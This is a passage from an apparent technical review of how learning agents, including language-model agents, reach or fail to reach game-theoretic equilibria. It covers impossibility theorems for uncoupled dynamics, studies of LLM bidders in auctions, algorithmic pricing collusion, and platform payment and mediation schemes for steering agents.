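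The format game illustrates the difficulty. In the mixed equilibrium, player 1 chooses L with probability 7/12, which depends only on player 2's payoffs. If player 2 gets −3 from a clash instead of −2, the probability becomes 4/7, even though player 1's own payoffs are unchanged.

The proof uses a family of three-player games in which changes to the others' payoffs move an agent's equilibrium strategy across a range. The agent can't tell which of these games it is in, so its rule must leave its strategy unchanged anywhere in that range. The rule therefore doesn't correct a small error in the agent's own strategy. This means the matrix describing how the process responds to small disturbances has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. Stability requires every eigenvalue to have a negative real part, which is impossible if they sum to zero.

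Rules outside this class can do better. Suppose each agent in the format game repeats its action if that was a best response to the other's last action, and otherwise chooses at random. This rule is uncoupled, but it falls outside the class because it involves chance and discrete rounds. After a mismatch, both agents choose at random, so they match in the next round with probability one half. Once they match, they repeat those actions in every later round. The theorem therefore does not rule out learning a pure equilibrium, such as the one where both choose L.

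*Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) notes that several uncoupled processes, in which agents start out knowing only their own payoffs, converge to approximate equilibria. These agents can learn about the others' payoffs only through play, and the paper proves that in some games with two actions per agent, the number of rounds needed to reach an approximate equilibrium must grow exponentially with the number of agents.

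Another way to try to reach equilibrium is to let the learning rule use extra internal variables, for instance to extrapolate trends in payoffs. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) shows that for any given mixed equilibrium, some rule of this kind can stabilise it, but each such rule fails in some other game. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) gives an example of two four-player games that have the same payoff matrices and the same mixed equilibrium, and differ only in who affects whose payoff. A rule that can lead to the equilibrium in one game cannot do so in the other. Designers should therefore retest a learning rule after changing the connections between agents.

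In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) place no restriction on what the agents know about each other's payoffs. Their theorem covers rules under which the agents' mixed strategies change continuously from their current values, without memory of earlier play. They ask for a rule whose recurrent states, those to which play can keep returning, are exactly the Nash equilibria. A rule that sends everyone to one equilibrium chosen in advance wouldn't qualify, because it would move agents away from the other equilibria.

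*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) describes a game for which no learning rule, in continuous or discrete time, has the equilibria as its only recurrent states. The game's equilibria form a closed loop. A rule with no other recurrent states would have to draw the whole space of mixed strategies onto that loop, which is impossible because the loop has a hole and the space doesn't. The additional recurrent state may be only an unstable resting point, which the agents would leave after any small disturbance.

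The game is also degenerate, meaning that its payoffs contain exact coincidences that a tiny change would remove. But Milionis and colleagues prove a similar result about approximate equilibria for a set of games of positive measure, so that result doesn't require exact coincidences. For exact equilibria, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) show in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* that every nondegenerate game has convergent dynamics. But they conjecture that agents could follow such dynamics efficiently only if P = PPAD, which would mean that a fast general method for finding Nash equilibria exists. They have confirmed this conjecture for three families of dynamics.

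### Learning the other agent's strategy

Under the rules so far, agents respond to past payoffs or current strategies. An agent can instead form beliefs about how its opponent plays and respond to those. This approach goes back to Kalai and Lehrer (1993). In their model, each agent starts with a probability distribution over the others' strategies for the whole repeated game, updates it by Bayes' rule after every round, and best-responds to its current beliefs. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) builds on this approach.

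Kalai and Lehrer require each agent's beliefs about the others' strategies to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent must not assign probability zero to anything that can happen. When agents meet this condition, their forecasts of future play become accurate, and play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

Suppose player 1 in the format game thinks that player 2 always chooses S (probability 0.5), always chooses L (0.3), or alternates, starting with L (0.2). Player 1 expects L with probability 0.5, which is above 5/12, so it chooses L. Player 2 also chooses L, which rules out "always S" and raises the probability of "always L" to 0.6. Both players then choose L again, which leaves only "always L".

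In fact, player 2's program starts with L and then copies player 1's previous choice. Player 1 never discovers this, because it never chooses S. Its theory of player 2 is wrong, but it forecasts correctly in every round they play. Both agents keep choosing L, which is an equilibrium outcome. If player 2 had instead chosen L twice and then S, its choices would have refuted all three theories, and player 1 could not have used Bayes' rule to work out what to believe next.

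Nachbar (1997) objected that two agents often can't both have a grain of truth in their beliefs and best-respond perfectly after every possible history. Rock-paper-scissors illustrates why. Suppose each agent expects the other to follow one of several simple cycles. Each will try to detect the other's cycle and beat it, so neither will follow a cycle. Each agent's actual strategy is then missing from the other's beliefs. Adding cycle-detecting strategies to the beliefs makes the best responses even more complicated.

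Norman (2022) replied that agents need to predict and respond well only along the path that play actually takes. Player 1's mistake about the copying program, for instance, does no harm. This removes the contradiction except in a class called MM* games. To check whether a game belongs to it, compare two numbers for each agent:

- $\varphi_i$ is the lowest expected payoff to which the others can hold agent $i$ when it best-responds to them.
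- $\Phi_i^{\star}$ is the most that agent $i$ can secure by committing to one action, if the others best-respond to it and break any ties against agent $i$.

The game is MM* if $\Phi_i^{\star} < \varphi_i$ for every agent. In the format game, player 1 can commit to L and get 5, which is above its $\varphi_1$ of 11/12, so the game is not MM*. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that commits to a throw gets −1, while its opponent can't otherwise hold it below 0. This is true of both agents, so the game is MM* and Norman's reply doesn't cover it.

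### Agents that respond to a sampled guess

Kang adapts this theory to language-model agents. These models generate their answers partly at random, and Kang cites evidence that their choices often fail to maximise expected payoff given the beliefs they state. Kang therefore models an agent that draws one theory about the opponent at random, weighted by the probability the agent currently gives each theory, and plans a best response to it for the rest of the game. Kang calls this posterior-sampling best response.

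Sampling costs the agent something while it is still uncertain. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and $p(g)$ is the probability of theory $g$, the expected loss compared with a best response to the full set of beliefs is at most

$$1 - \sum_g p(g)^2,$$

which is the chance that two independent draws differ. In the format game, let player 1 be 90 per cent sure that player 2 always chooses L and otherwise expect it always to choose S. Choosing L earns 4.3 on average. The sampling agent chooses S one time in ten and earns 3.72, a loss of 0.58. The formula gives 0.18, which is 1.26 on the format game's seven-point payoff range. As the evidence accumulates, the loss disappears.

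Kang proves that, for any tolerance, there is almost surely a round after which such agents' future play stays within that tolerance of some approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. The measure of closeness gives most weight to the near future, and differences that appear only after the next ten rounds count for less than a thousandth. The theorem doesn't limit how long the agents may take to get there, identify the equilibrium, or describe what the agents would do after a history that never occurs.

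The proof assumes that all agents see every action and that the game is not MM*. It also assumes that each agent considers a finite set of opponent strategies that includes the true one, rules out in the long run every strategy that would call for a different plan, and carries out the plan it chooses. Kang extends the result to agents that see only noisy, private payoffs and must also learn their own payoff tables.

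Kang had two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, play each other in five repeated games. Two were a Battle of the Sexes and a Prisoner's Dilemma. The other three involved shop promotions, a helper whose recipient may shirk, and a seller who may pass off poor goods. Each match lasted at least 200 rounds, and from then on each round had a 0.75 chance of being followed by another. Kang ran 20 matches per condition and scored rounds 190 to 200.

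Each agent used one of three procedures. Direct agents chose an action without explicit reasoning, and predict-then-act agents first predicted the opponent's next move. In posterior-sampling agents, the language model only guessed which strategy from a menu the opponent was using. Ordinary code then simulated the agent's options against that strategy and chose the action.

Kang first counted an action pair as a pass if it belonged either to a single-round equilibrium or to a chosen cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. All three procedures scored 100 per cent in every game, except that direct agents scored 0 in the seller game. The test is lenient. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both pass, so agents choosing at random would score about 50 per cent.

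Kang then described one cooperative pair of strategies in the prompt, told each agent to expect the other to follow its part, and counted only the actions on the path of play those strategies produce.

| Game | Direct | Predict-then-act | Posterior sampling | Posterior sampling, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 0% | 0% | 100% | 78.6% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 72.7% |
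| Promotions | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75.9% |
| Helper and recipient | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 79.1% |
| Seller and buyer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75.0% |

With unknown payoffs, the other two procedures scored between 0 and 15 per cent. In the Battle of the Sexes, direct agents matched each other in every scored round, but never on the outcome given in the prompt.

The difference between the procedures is large, but much of it may come from the planning code. Once the model repeats the strategy it was prompted to expect, the code computes a good reply. Kang describes the result as evidence that agents can carry out a target strategy when they already have favourable beliefs. It is much weaker evidence that a language model will reach an equilibrium by reasoning on its own.

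### Whether the assumptions hold for deployed models

The menu assumption is the hardest to meet. Kang's proof uses menus of eight deterministic strategies, and Kang verifies that an agent can rule out the wrong ones if its opponent follows the cooperative equilibrium strategy. But the opponent in the experiments was another sampling agent, which chose its strategy again in each round. Kang also notes that the menus in the experimental code may be broader than those in the proof. Another company's agent is even less likely to match a strategy on the menu.

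Giving every possible next action a positive probability, as language models usually do, does not guarantee that an agent meets the grain-of-truth condition. Suppose an agent is certain that its partner chooses between L and R by tossing a fair coin in every round. The agent gives every finite record of play a positive probability. If the partner always chooses L, the agent will still expect L half the time after a thousand rounds, because it considers no other theory. The condition fails because the infinite sequence of Ls has probability zero under the agent's beliefs.

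Kang argues that the opponent's own learning is not an obstacle, because a fixed learning rule is a strategy for the repeated game. As with any programmed player, this argument holds only until a vendor updates the underlying model.

### How little a repeated-game equilibrium settles

Even if all the assumptions hold, the designer knows only that the agents will approach some equilibrium of the repeated game. In Kang's Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and an agent that defects alone gets 5. If each agent cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, cooperating is worth $3/(1-\delta)$ to an agent that discounts each further round by $\delta$, and defecting is worth 5. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if $\delta$ is at least 0.4, but permanent defection is also an equilibrium.

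The folk theorem for repeated games, which predates Tennenholtz's similar result for programs, generalises this. If the agents in the format game are patient enough, an equilibrium can sustain any feasible average payoffs above 11/12. The agents could even be in equilibrium while deliberately clashing in every second round. Suppose they repeat a four-round cycle in which they both choose L, clash, both choose S, and clash again, for an average of 1 each. An agent that avoids a clash may gain 5 at once, but if its partner then holds it to 11/12, it loses 1/12 in each later round. An agent that cares about the next several hundred rounds will therefore keep to the cycle. Under Kang's theorem, this would count as convergence to equilibrium, though no designer would want it.

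Regret leads to a different prediction here because it holds the other agent's actions fixed. An agent that cooperates throughout Kang's Prisoner's Dilemma has an external regret of 2 per round, because defecting would have earned 5 against the same actions. Agents whose regret vanishes must therefore defect in almost every round, even though each could do better by accounting for its partner's reactions. A designer needs to know which kind of learner is in use before relying on either theory.

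### Learning to charge high prices

When the agents are competing sellers, cooperation means high prices, which is bad for their customers. Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020 that simple pricing agents could arrive there without any instruction to collude. They used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run value of each price $a$ in each situation $s$. Here the situation is the set of prices in the previous round. After earning a profit $r$ and moving to situation $s'$, the agent updates its estimate:

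$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. In simulated markets with two sellers, prices settled above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one agent to undercut the other, the rival cut its price too, and both then returned to high prices. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to punish undercutting, as in a repeated-game equilibrium.

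*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews work that attributes high prices to too little exploration or to the structure of the learning rule, rather than to punishment. In a simplified example, each agent keeps one value estimate per price. Two sellers earn 3 each at high prices and 1 each at low ones, while a seller that undercuts alone earns 5. One agent has tried the low price only when its rival's was also low, so it values that price at 1. Later both try the high price and earn 3. If the agent then stops exploring, it will keep the high price and never learn that undercutting would earn 5. It has an external regret of 2 per round, and the outcome isn't a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game or, with no punishment in place, of the repeated game.

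*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a comparison of Q-learning agents without memory. Agents that saw what every price would have earned reached competitive prices, while agents that saw only what their own prices earned charged more. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that much simpler pricing software, which estimates demand and then sets the best price for that estimate, can also produce high prices if its model of demand is wrong.

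de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested the punishment explanation directly. They reproduced the high prices and the response to undercutting, then stopped the agents from learning and examined their final strategies. The apparent punishment deterred only a deviation that no profit-maximising seller would choose. High prices survived because the agents never tried the profitable deviations. A rival that did look for them could therefore exploit these agents.

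This doesn't mean that learning agents never reach a collusive equilibrium. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms sometimes learn high prices that are best responses to each other, and do so much faster than Q-learning. But collusion may depend on whom the agents trained with. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites work in which prices became competitive when the agents met opponents they had not trained against, much as Hanabi partners fail when they have learned different private codes. (Language models that set prices are a separate case.)

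*Who Leads and Who Collects* also cites evidence from a real market. A study of German petrol stations found that margins in local two-firm markets rose after both firms adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This suggests that the interaction between the programs matters. However, margins alone can't show whether either station could have earned more by undercutting the other, so they can't establish whether the programs had reached an equilibrium.

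## Changing incentives so that agents comply

The owner of an online marketplace usually can't choose its customers' pricing or bidding programs, or decide how those programs learn, but it can try to design the interaction so that agents pursuing their own payoffs do what it wants. These designs differ mainly in how much agents must know and believe before they will comply. Designs that give each agent a dominant strategy require the least, because the agent needs to know only the rules and its own payoffs.

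### Truthful bidding in a second-price auction

Suppose an item is worth $v$ to an agent in a sealed-bid second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Let $m$ be the highest of the other bids. The agent earns $v - m$ if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it wants to win exactly when $m$ is below $v$. Bidding $v$ achieves this. Any other bid $b$ changes the agent's payoff only if $m$ falls between $b$ and $v$:

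- If $b$ is above $v$ and $m$ lies between them, the agent wins but pays more than the item is worth, and loses $m - v$.
- If $b$ is below $v$ and $m$ lies between them, the agent misses a profit of $v - m$.

Ties don't alter the conclusion. Bidding $v$ is never worse than another bid and sometimes better, so it is dominant, although only weakly.

The proof assumes that the agent's own bid doesn't affect the price. If the platform can invent a rival bid just below the winner's, the winner pays roughly what it bid and should have bid less. The proof also covers only a single auction. When learning agents bid repeatedly, as in the earlier example, a user can gain by exaggerating the item's value to their own agent.

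Platforms sometimes misdescribe the incentives their auctions create. Google sold advertising by a generalised second-price auction, which fills several positions on a page and charges each winner the next-highest bid for every click. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) recounts that Google incorrectly told advertisers that bidding their value was a dominant strategy. Suppose the top position brings 100 clicks and the next one 80. An advertiser values a click at 10, and its two rivals bid 8 and 2. If it trusts Google's claim and bids 10, it gets the top position at 8 a click and makes a profit of 200. If it bids 7, it gets the lower position at 2 a click and makes a profit of 640.

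### Making the dominant strategy easy to see

An agent may not recognise a dominant strategy even when one exists. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed a stricter standard. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where an agent could first deviate from it, the best possible outcome of deviating is no better than the worst possible outcome of following it. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if it has an equilibrium in such strategies. Li shows that obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that a cognitively limited agent can recognise as weakly dominant.

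The sealed-bid auction fails this test. An agent that values the item at \$3.50 and bids that amount may win nothing. If it bids \$7 instead, it might win the item at a price of zero and gain \$3.50. To see that bidding \$7 is a mistake, the agent has to compare the two bids separately for each possible rival bid.

In an ascending clock auction, an agent can see its best strategy without predicting what its rivals will do. The price rises in steps, each agent chooses whether to stay or leave, and the last one left wins at the price where its final rival dropped out. If the item is worth \$3.50 to an agent and the price is \$2, the agent can't lose money by planning to stay until \$3.50, and it would earn nothing by leaving now. If the price reaches \$4, leaving still earns nothing, and staying can only break even or lose money.

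Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, suggests another reason why the clock helps. Suppose bids must be whole dollars and nobody wins a tie. The dominant bid for a value of \$3.50 is then \$4. Comparing \$4 with \$7 requires checking three possible rival bids, but comparing it with \$3 requires only one, a rival bid of \$3. Every one-dollar step towards \$4 is an improvement, so an agent can find the dominant bid from any starting bid by small steps. The clock presents these small comparisons one at a time.

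An experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, which Zhang reviews, helps separate the two explanations. In one treatment, people submitted a sealed bid and then watched a clock carry it out. This format is not obviously strategy-proof, yet it removed about half of the difference in errors between the sealed-bid auction and a clock on which bidders see their rivals leave. Letting people decide as the clock ran accounted for a further 12 per cent (not statistically significant), and showing them when rivals left accounted for almost 40 per cent. Zhang attributes the improvement in the first treatment to the small comparisons, but acknowledges that learning from feedback could also explain it.

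Obvious strategy-proofness also doesn't account for how hard it is to find the right action. As Zhang points out, a Sudoku puzzle with one solution satisfies even a stronger version of the standard, because there are no other players and no other answer does better than the correct one. A bidding agent that must estimate what an item is worth to its owner faces this sort of difficulty, and a clock auction won't help it much.

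### How often people and language models bid truthfully

People often fail to bid truthfully. In an experiment by Kagel and Levin (1993), 67 per cent of bids in second-price auctions were above the bidder's value, 27 per cent were equal to it and 6 per cent were below. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses these figures as a benchmark for language models. It also reconstructs people's average errors from published summaries of several experiments. The average error is about 9.3 per cent of the average truthful bid in sealed-bid auctions, 5.8 per cent in clock auctions that hide rivals' exits, and 3.5 per cent in clock auctions that show them. Because these errors are reconstructed, their order is more reliable than their sizes.

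The older language models that Shah and colleagues tested also missed the dominant strategy, but mostly in the opposite direction. In auctions with three bidders and independent values, 31 per cent of GPT-4o's sealed bids were within 2 per cent of its value. Of the rest, 81 per cent were too low. GPT-5 mini, which reasons at length before answering, had an average error of 0.2 per cent. However, it recorded no bids in the clock auctions, where it stated the dominant strategy but never completed the price-by-price procedure. An agent can therefore fail to carry out the right choice even when the format makes that choice easier to see.

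*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) compared how four models bid in sealed-bid and clock auctions. Each auction had three bidders, whose values were drawn independently from the whole numbers 0 to 49. The clock auctions didn't reveal when rivals dropped out. The table gives the average difference in dollars between bid and value.

| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
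| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

All four models came closer to truthful bidding in the clock auction than in the sealed-bid auction. The averages understate the sealed-bid errors because bids that are too high cancel bids that are too low. Claude's average absolute error, for example, was about \$2.

These errors cost the bidder little, which may be one reason they persist. Suppose an agent with a value of \$35 bids \$3.30 too little while its two rivals bid truthfully. About 9 per cent of the time, it loses an item it should have won, but its expected profit falls only from about \$5.95 to \$5.80, a difference its owner could easily overlook. The platform has more reason to care, since the item then goes to a bidder who values it less.

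GPT-4o seems to have followed a habit regardless of the payment rule. In its written plans, it said it would bid below value in 66 per cent of first-price auctions, where bidding low makes sense, and in 68 per cent of second-price auctions, where it doesn't.

Zhu and colleagues then kept the sealed bid and changed the explanation. Describing the outcomes of winning and losing, and adding that the bid doesn't set the payment, reduced the average absolute error from \$3.20 to \$1.29. A shorter statement that the bid determines whether one wins, but not what one pays, reduced it to \$1.95. Neither improvement remains significant at the 5 per cent level after a correction for all twenty wordings tested. Asking models to consider the worst case made their plans mention it 43 per cent of the time instead of 2, but didn't detectably improve the bids. A platform designer should therefore judge such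 instructions by their effect on the bids rather than by how sensible the plans sound.

Explanations also helped in school matching, where each student does best by ranking schools honestly. Without an explanation, the four models put between 1 and 8 per cent of school pairs in the wrong order. Telling the models that a rejection only redirects an application to the next choice cut the average from 4.2 to 0.2 per cent.

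More capable models need less help but can still misread the rules. Under the standard wording, bids by GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed from their values by an average of 3 cents. Zhu and colleagues then described the same payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids. Both GPT-5 models still bid truthfully, but Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to \$8.70 and Gemini's from 12 cents to \$2.24. Many of Sonnet's plans mistook the auction for a first-price auction and correctly derived the equilibrium for that format, which with three bidders is to bid two-thirds of one's value. Rewording the rules can change behaviour as much as changing the rules themselves, so a platform should test each new wording with the models its customers use.

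### Promising payments that nobody collects

The format game has no dominant strategy, but a platform can create one by promising payments. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, consider a party that can't redesign the game, forbid any action or charge the agents. It can only commit to non-negative payments that depend on what the agents choose. The party assumes that the agents never use dominated strategies. If its promises then lead them to a desired outcome and it ends up paying $k$, it has a $k$-implementation of that outcome.

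Madmon and Tennenholtz apply this to the format game. The platform promises player 1 a bonus of 8 if player 1 chooses L and player 2 chooses S. It promises player 2 the same bonus if player 2 chooses L and player 1 chooses S. The payoffs become:

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: S |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: L** | 5, 3 | 6, −2 |
| **Player 1: S** | −2, 6 | 3, 5 |

If player 2 chooses L, player 1 now gets 5 from L and −2 from S. If player 2 chooses S, player 1 gets 6 from L and 3 from S. Player 2 gets 3 from L and −2 from S if player 1 chooses L, and 6 from L and 5 from S if player 1 chooses S. L is therefore strictly dominant for both players. They both choose it, so the platform pays neither bonus.

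The platform can get any pure equilibrium for free in this way, because it compensates an agent only when another agent deviates. For other outcomes, it has to pay even when everybody complies. In the earlier plan where player 2's agent adds structured summaries, player 2 gains 1 by leaving them out when player 1 complies, so the platform would have to pay player 2 at least 1 in every round. That may still be worth it, since the summaries raise the two players' total payoff by 2.

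A promise that costs nothing when all agents comply can still cost the platform money if they make mistakes. If each agent intends to choose L but independently errs one time in ten, exactly one of them chooses S with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The platform then pays 8, for an expected payment of 1.44 a round. Promising player 1 only 6 would still make L dominant and would lower the expected payment to 1.26.

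Promising a larger bonus isn't always safer. With a bonus of 8, the two owners together get 4 from a clash and 8 if both agents choose L. But with a bonus above 12, the owners would together earn more by clashing on purpose and sharing the money.

The agents also have to believe that the platform would pay. Suppose player 2 expects player 1 to choose S and thinks the platform would keep its promise with probability $c$. Player 2's expected payoff is then $8c - 2$ from L and 5 from S, so L is better only if $c$ exceeds 7/8. For player 1, the threshold is only 5/8. The platform never pays when the scheme works, so the agents never see evidence that it would. Depositing the bonuses with a third party would reassure them more than the platform's record.

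Unlike a second-price auction, this scheme requires the platform to know the agents' payoffs. If agreement on S is actually worth 7 to player 2 instead of 5, the bonus of 8 no longer makes L dominant for player 2. Player 2 might still choose L because it realises that L is dominant for player 1. But then it has to know player 1's payoffs and trust player 1 to be rational, which the bonus was meant to make unnecessary. The platform also has to work out how much money is worth 8 units of utility to each owner before it can promise the bonus.

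Madmon and Tennenholtz think such payments are plausible on commercial platforms that already charge for API calls or computing, because those platforms can adjust their prices. Open-source and decentralised systems often have nobody who could make the payments. If a platform can ban an option, as with the market-price tool in the agent-design game, a ban may be simpler than payments.

### Recommendations that agents want to obey

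The bonuses favour player 1, because both agents choose L every time. The mediator from earlier that tosses a fair coin, and recommends L to both or S to both, treats them alike. Let $\mu(a_i, a_{-i})$ be the probability that a mediator recommends action $a_i$ to agent $i$ and $a_{-i}$ to the others. Its recommendations form a correlated equilibrium if, for every agent $i$, every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$,

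$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \mu(a_i, a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

The left-hand side of this obedience inequality is the agent's average gain from obeying that recommendation instead of switching, multiplied by the probability of receiving it. For the fair coin, this is ½ × (5 + 2) = 3.5 when an agent hears its preferred format and ½ × (3 + 2) = 2.5 when it hears the other. Both values are positive, so obeying is each agent's best response if the other obeys.

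That condition can fail. Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 will obey with probability $r$ and otherwise choose the other format. As before, player 1 does better with L whenever player 2 is more than 5/12 likely to choose L. So player 1 should follow a recommendation of L if $r$ is at least 5/12, but a recommendation of S only if $r$ is at least 7/12. As an agent's doubt grows, it will therefore stop following the recommendation it likes less before it stops following the one it prefers.

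If each agent thinks the other obeys half the time, player 1 always chooses L and player 2 always chooses S, so they clash in every round. Each still obeys half the time, when the mediator recommends the format it prefers. An agent that checked only the other's overall obedience rate would therefore find its belief confirmed. It would have to check the obedience rate for each recommendation separately to discover the problem.

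The platform can remove the doubt by promising a bonus of 8 to an agent that obeys when the other does not. If player 1 is told to choose S and player 2 chooses L, player 1 now gets 6 by obeying and 5 by switching to L. If player 1 is told to choose L and player 2 chooses S, it gets 6 by obeying and 3 by switching. The same holds for player 2 with the formats exchanged. Obeying is now dominant, and the platform pays nothing as long as both agents obey.

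### Steering agents that learn

Learning agents may never work out that a strategy is dominant, but they can respond to what they earn. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, study how a mediator can use payments to steer such agents to an equilibrium it chooses. The mediator knows the game, watches the agents play for $T$ rounds, and can make non-negative payments that depend on their actions. In some versions it also recommends actions. The mediator assumes only that each agent's average regret, counting the payments on offer, approaches zero, and that it knows a bound on that regret. It succeeds if the agents' play approaches the target equilibrium and its own average payment approaches zero.

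In the format game, the bonuses of 8 can do this. Suppose the agents have settled on S. The platform pays no bonus while both choose S, but player 1 would have earned 6 from L instead of 3, so its regret grows until it switches. The platform then pays player 1 a bonus of 8 in each round that player 2 keeps choosing S. Player 2 gets −2 in these rounds but would get 3 from L, so it eventually switches too, and the payments stop. If player 2 takes ten rounds to switch, the platform pays 80.

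Some target equilibria are weak, so an agent can deviate without losing anything. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a small reward $\alpha$ for playing the target action. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, the mediator pays an agent $\alpha$ when everyone plays the target and $1 + \alpha$ when the agent plays it but someone else doesn't. The target action now earns the agent at least $\alpha$ more than any alternative, whatever the others do.

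This is why the average payment can vanish. An agent that deviates in a share $\delta$ of the rounds has an average regret of at least $\alpha\delta$. If its average regret is at most $\rho$, then $\delta$ is at most $\rho/\alpha$. With two agents, the mediator pays each of them at most

$$\alpha + \frac{\rho}{\alpha}$$

a round, where the first term is the small reward and the second covers the other agent's deviations. Choosing $\alpha = \sqrt{\rho}$ makes this bound as small as possible, at $2\sqrt{\rho}$. If $\rho$ is 0.0001, for example, each agent deviates at most 1 per cent of the time and receives at most 0.02 a round.

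Reaching that point can take a long time. Standard learning algorithms have an average regret of roughly $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, which falls to 0.0001 only after 100 million rounds. The average payment shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds, and the total payment grows eightfold. Zhang and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants in their bounds, and actual learners may respond much sooner.

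No fixed total budget is enough to guarantee that no-regret agents reach the chosen equilibrium. An agent's total regret can grow without limit even as its average regret vanishes, for instance in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. Some learners can therefore keep playing the wrong equilibrium until the mediator has spent its money. In the format game, once the platform can no longer offer the bonuses, agents that choose S incur no further regret and have no reason to switch. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any fixed total budget, some no-regret agents play the wrong equilibrium in all but finitely many rounds.

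#### What the mediator can observe

In a game with simultaneous moves, the mediator sees every agent's choice and can steer the agents while keeping its payments in each round within a fixed limit. Steering is harder in a game with several stages, because the mediator may see only the moves that occurred and not what the agents would have done at points the game did not reach. A fixed limit per round is still enough if the mediator can see the agents' full strategies, but Zhang and colleagues show that no fixed limit works for every game if it sees only the moves.

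In one example, $n$ agents each choose stag or hare without knowing which of two situations they are in. Usually chance picks one agent to act alone, and that agent earns ½ from hare and nothing from stag. With probability $1/(n+1)$, the agents instead hunt together, choosing in turn, starting with a random agent. If all choose stag, each earns 1, but as soon as one chooses hare, the hunt ends and everyone earns nothing. Everyone choosing stag is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing hare, but the total payoff is twice as high in the stag equilibrium.

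Suppose all the agents choose hare. The mediator could reward an agent for choosing stag when it acts alone, but it would have to keep paying after everyone had switched to stag. It could instead reward an agent for opening a joint hunt with stag when the next agent chooses hare, and these payments would stop once everyone chose stag. But each agent has only a $1/(n(n+1))$ chance of opening a joint hunt, so the reward must exceed $n/2$ to outweigh what the agent gives up by choosing stag when it acts alone. With 100 agents, that is more than 50 times the largest payoff in the game.

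Steering becomes possible again if the limit per round can grow with $T$. But the bound on the average payment then shrinks only as $T^{-1/8}$, so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. A platform that hosts its customers' agents might avoid this by querying them about situations that haven't arisen, but platforms usually can't query outside agents this way.

#### When payments need advice

Payments alone cannot steer agents to every mixed equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents earn 1 if their actions match and −1 if they don't, and a mediator wants them to randomise. The agents can keep choosing the same action without regret unless the mediator keeps paying them to do otherwise. If the mediator can also send private recommendations, it can do the randomising itself. Obeying the recommendations is then a pure equilibrium of the game with messages,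 so the same payment methods apply. This extends the results to correlated equilibria, including the fair coin in the format game.

Zhang and colleagues also give a version in which the mediator looks for the best equilibrium while it steers. The average payment then shrinks as $T^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes 64 times as many rounds. This version works only if the agents move simultaneously or the mediator can see their full strategies. Whether a mediator can do the same in a multi-stage game when it sees only the moves remains an open problem.

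All these results depend on the agents responding to regret. If player 2's program always chooses S, player 1 learns to choose L and collects the bonus, and the platform pays 8 in every round for as long as it keeps the promise.

### When the agents run the mechanism

So far the platform has counted the bids, tossed the coin and sent the messages itself. In a distributed system, the agents may have to do some of this work, and a rule that makes honest bidding a dominant strategy doesn't make it worthwhile to do the work honestly. Suppose agent 1 values an item at 10 and agent 2 values it at 6. They bid truthfully in a second-price auction, but agent 2's bid reaches the platform through agent 1's computer. Agent 1 wins and should pay 6, but if it changes agent 2's bid to 0 before passing it on, it pays nothing.

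*Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes* (Shneidman and Parkes, 2004) divides an agent's actions into revealing its own information, passing on messages and performing computations. The specified program is a faithful implementation if, whatever private information the agents have, no agent can gain by departing from one or more parts of it when the others follow it.

In the auction, agent 2 could sign its bid so that agent 1 can't alter it, and send a copy by another route so that agent 1 can't suppress it. If the agents also compute the result, the platform can give the same calculation to several of them and penalise any mismatch. These checks work best when the agents that perform them don't benefit from a wrong answer.

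The format game's coin gives another example. If player 1 tosses it and reports the result, player 1 will report L every time. The agents can instead produce the coin together:

1. Player 1 picks 0 or 1 at random and publishes it in encrypted form, so that player 2 can't read it and player 1 can't change it.
2. Player 2 announces 0 or 1 at random.
3. Player 1 reveals its number. Both agents use L if the numbers match and S if they don't. If player 1 refuses to reveal its number, they use S.

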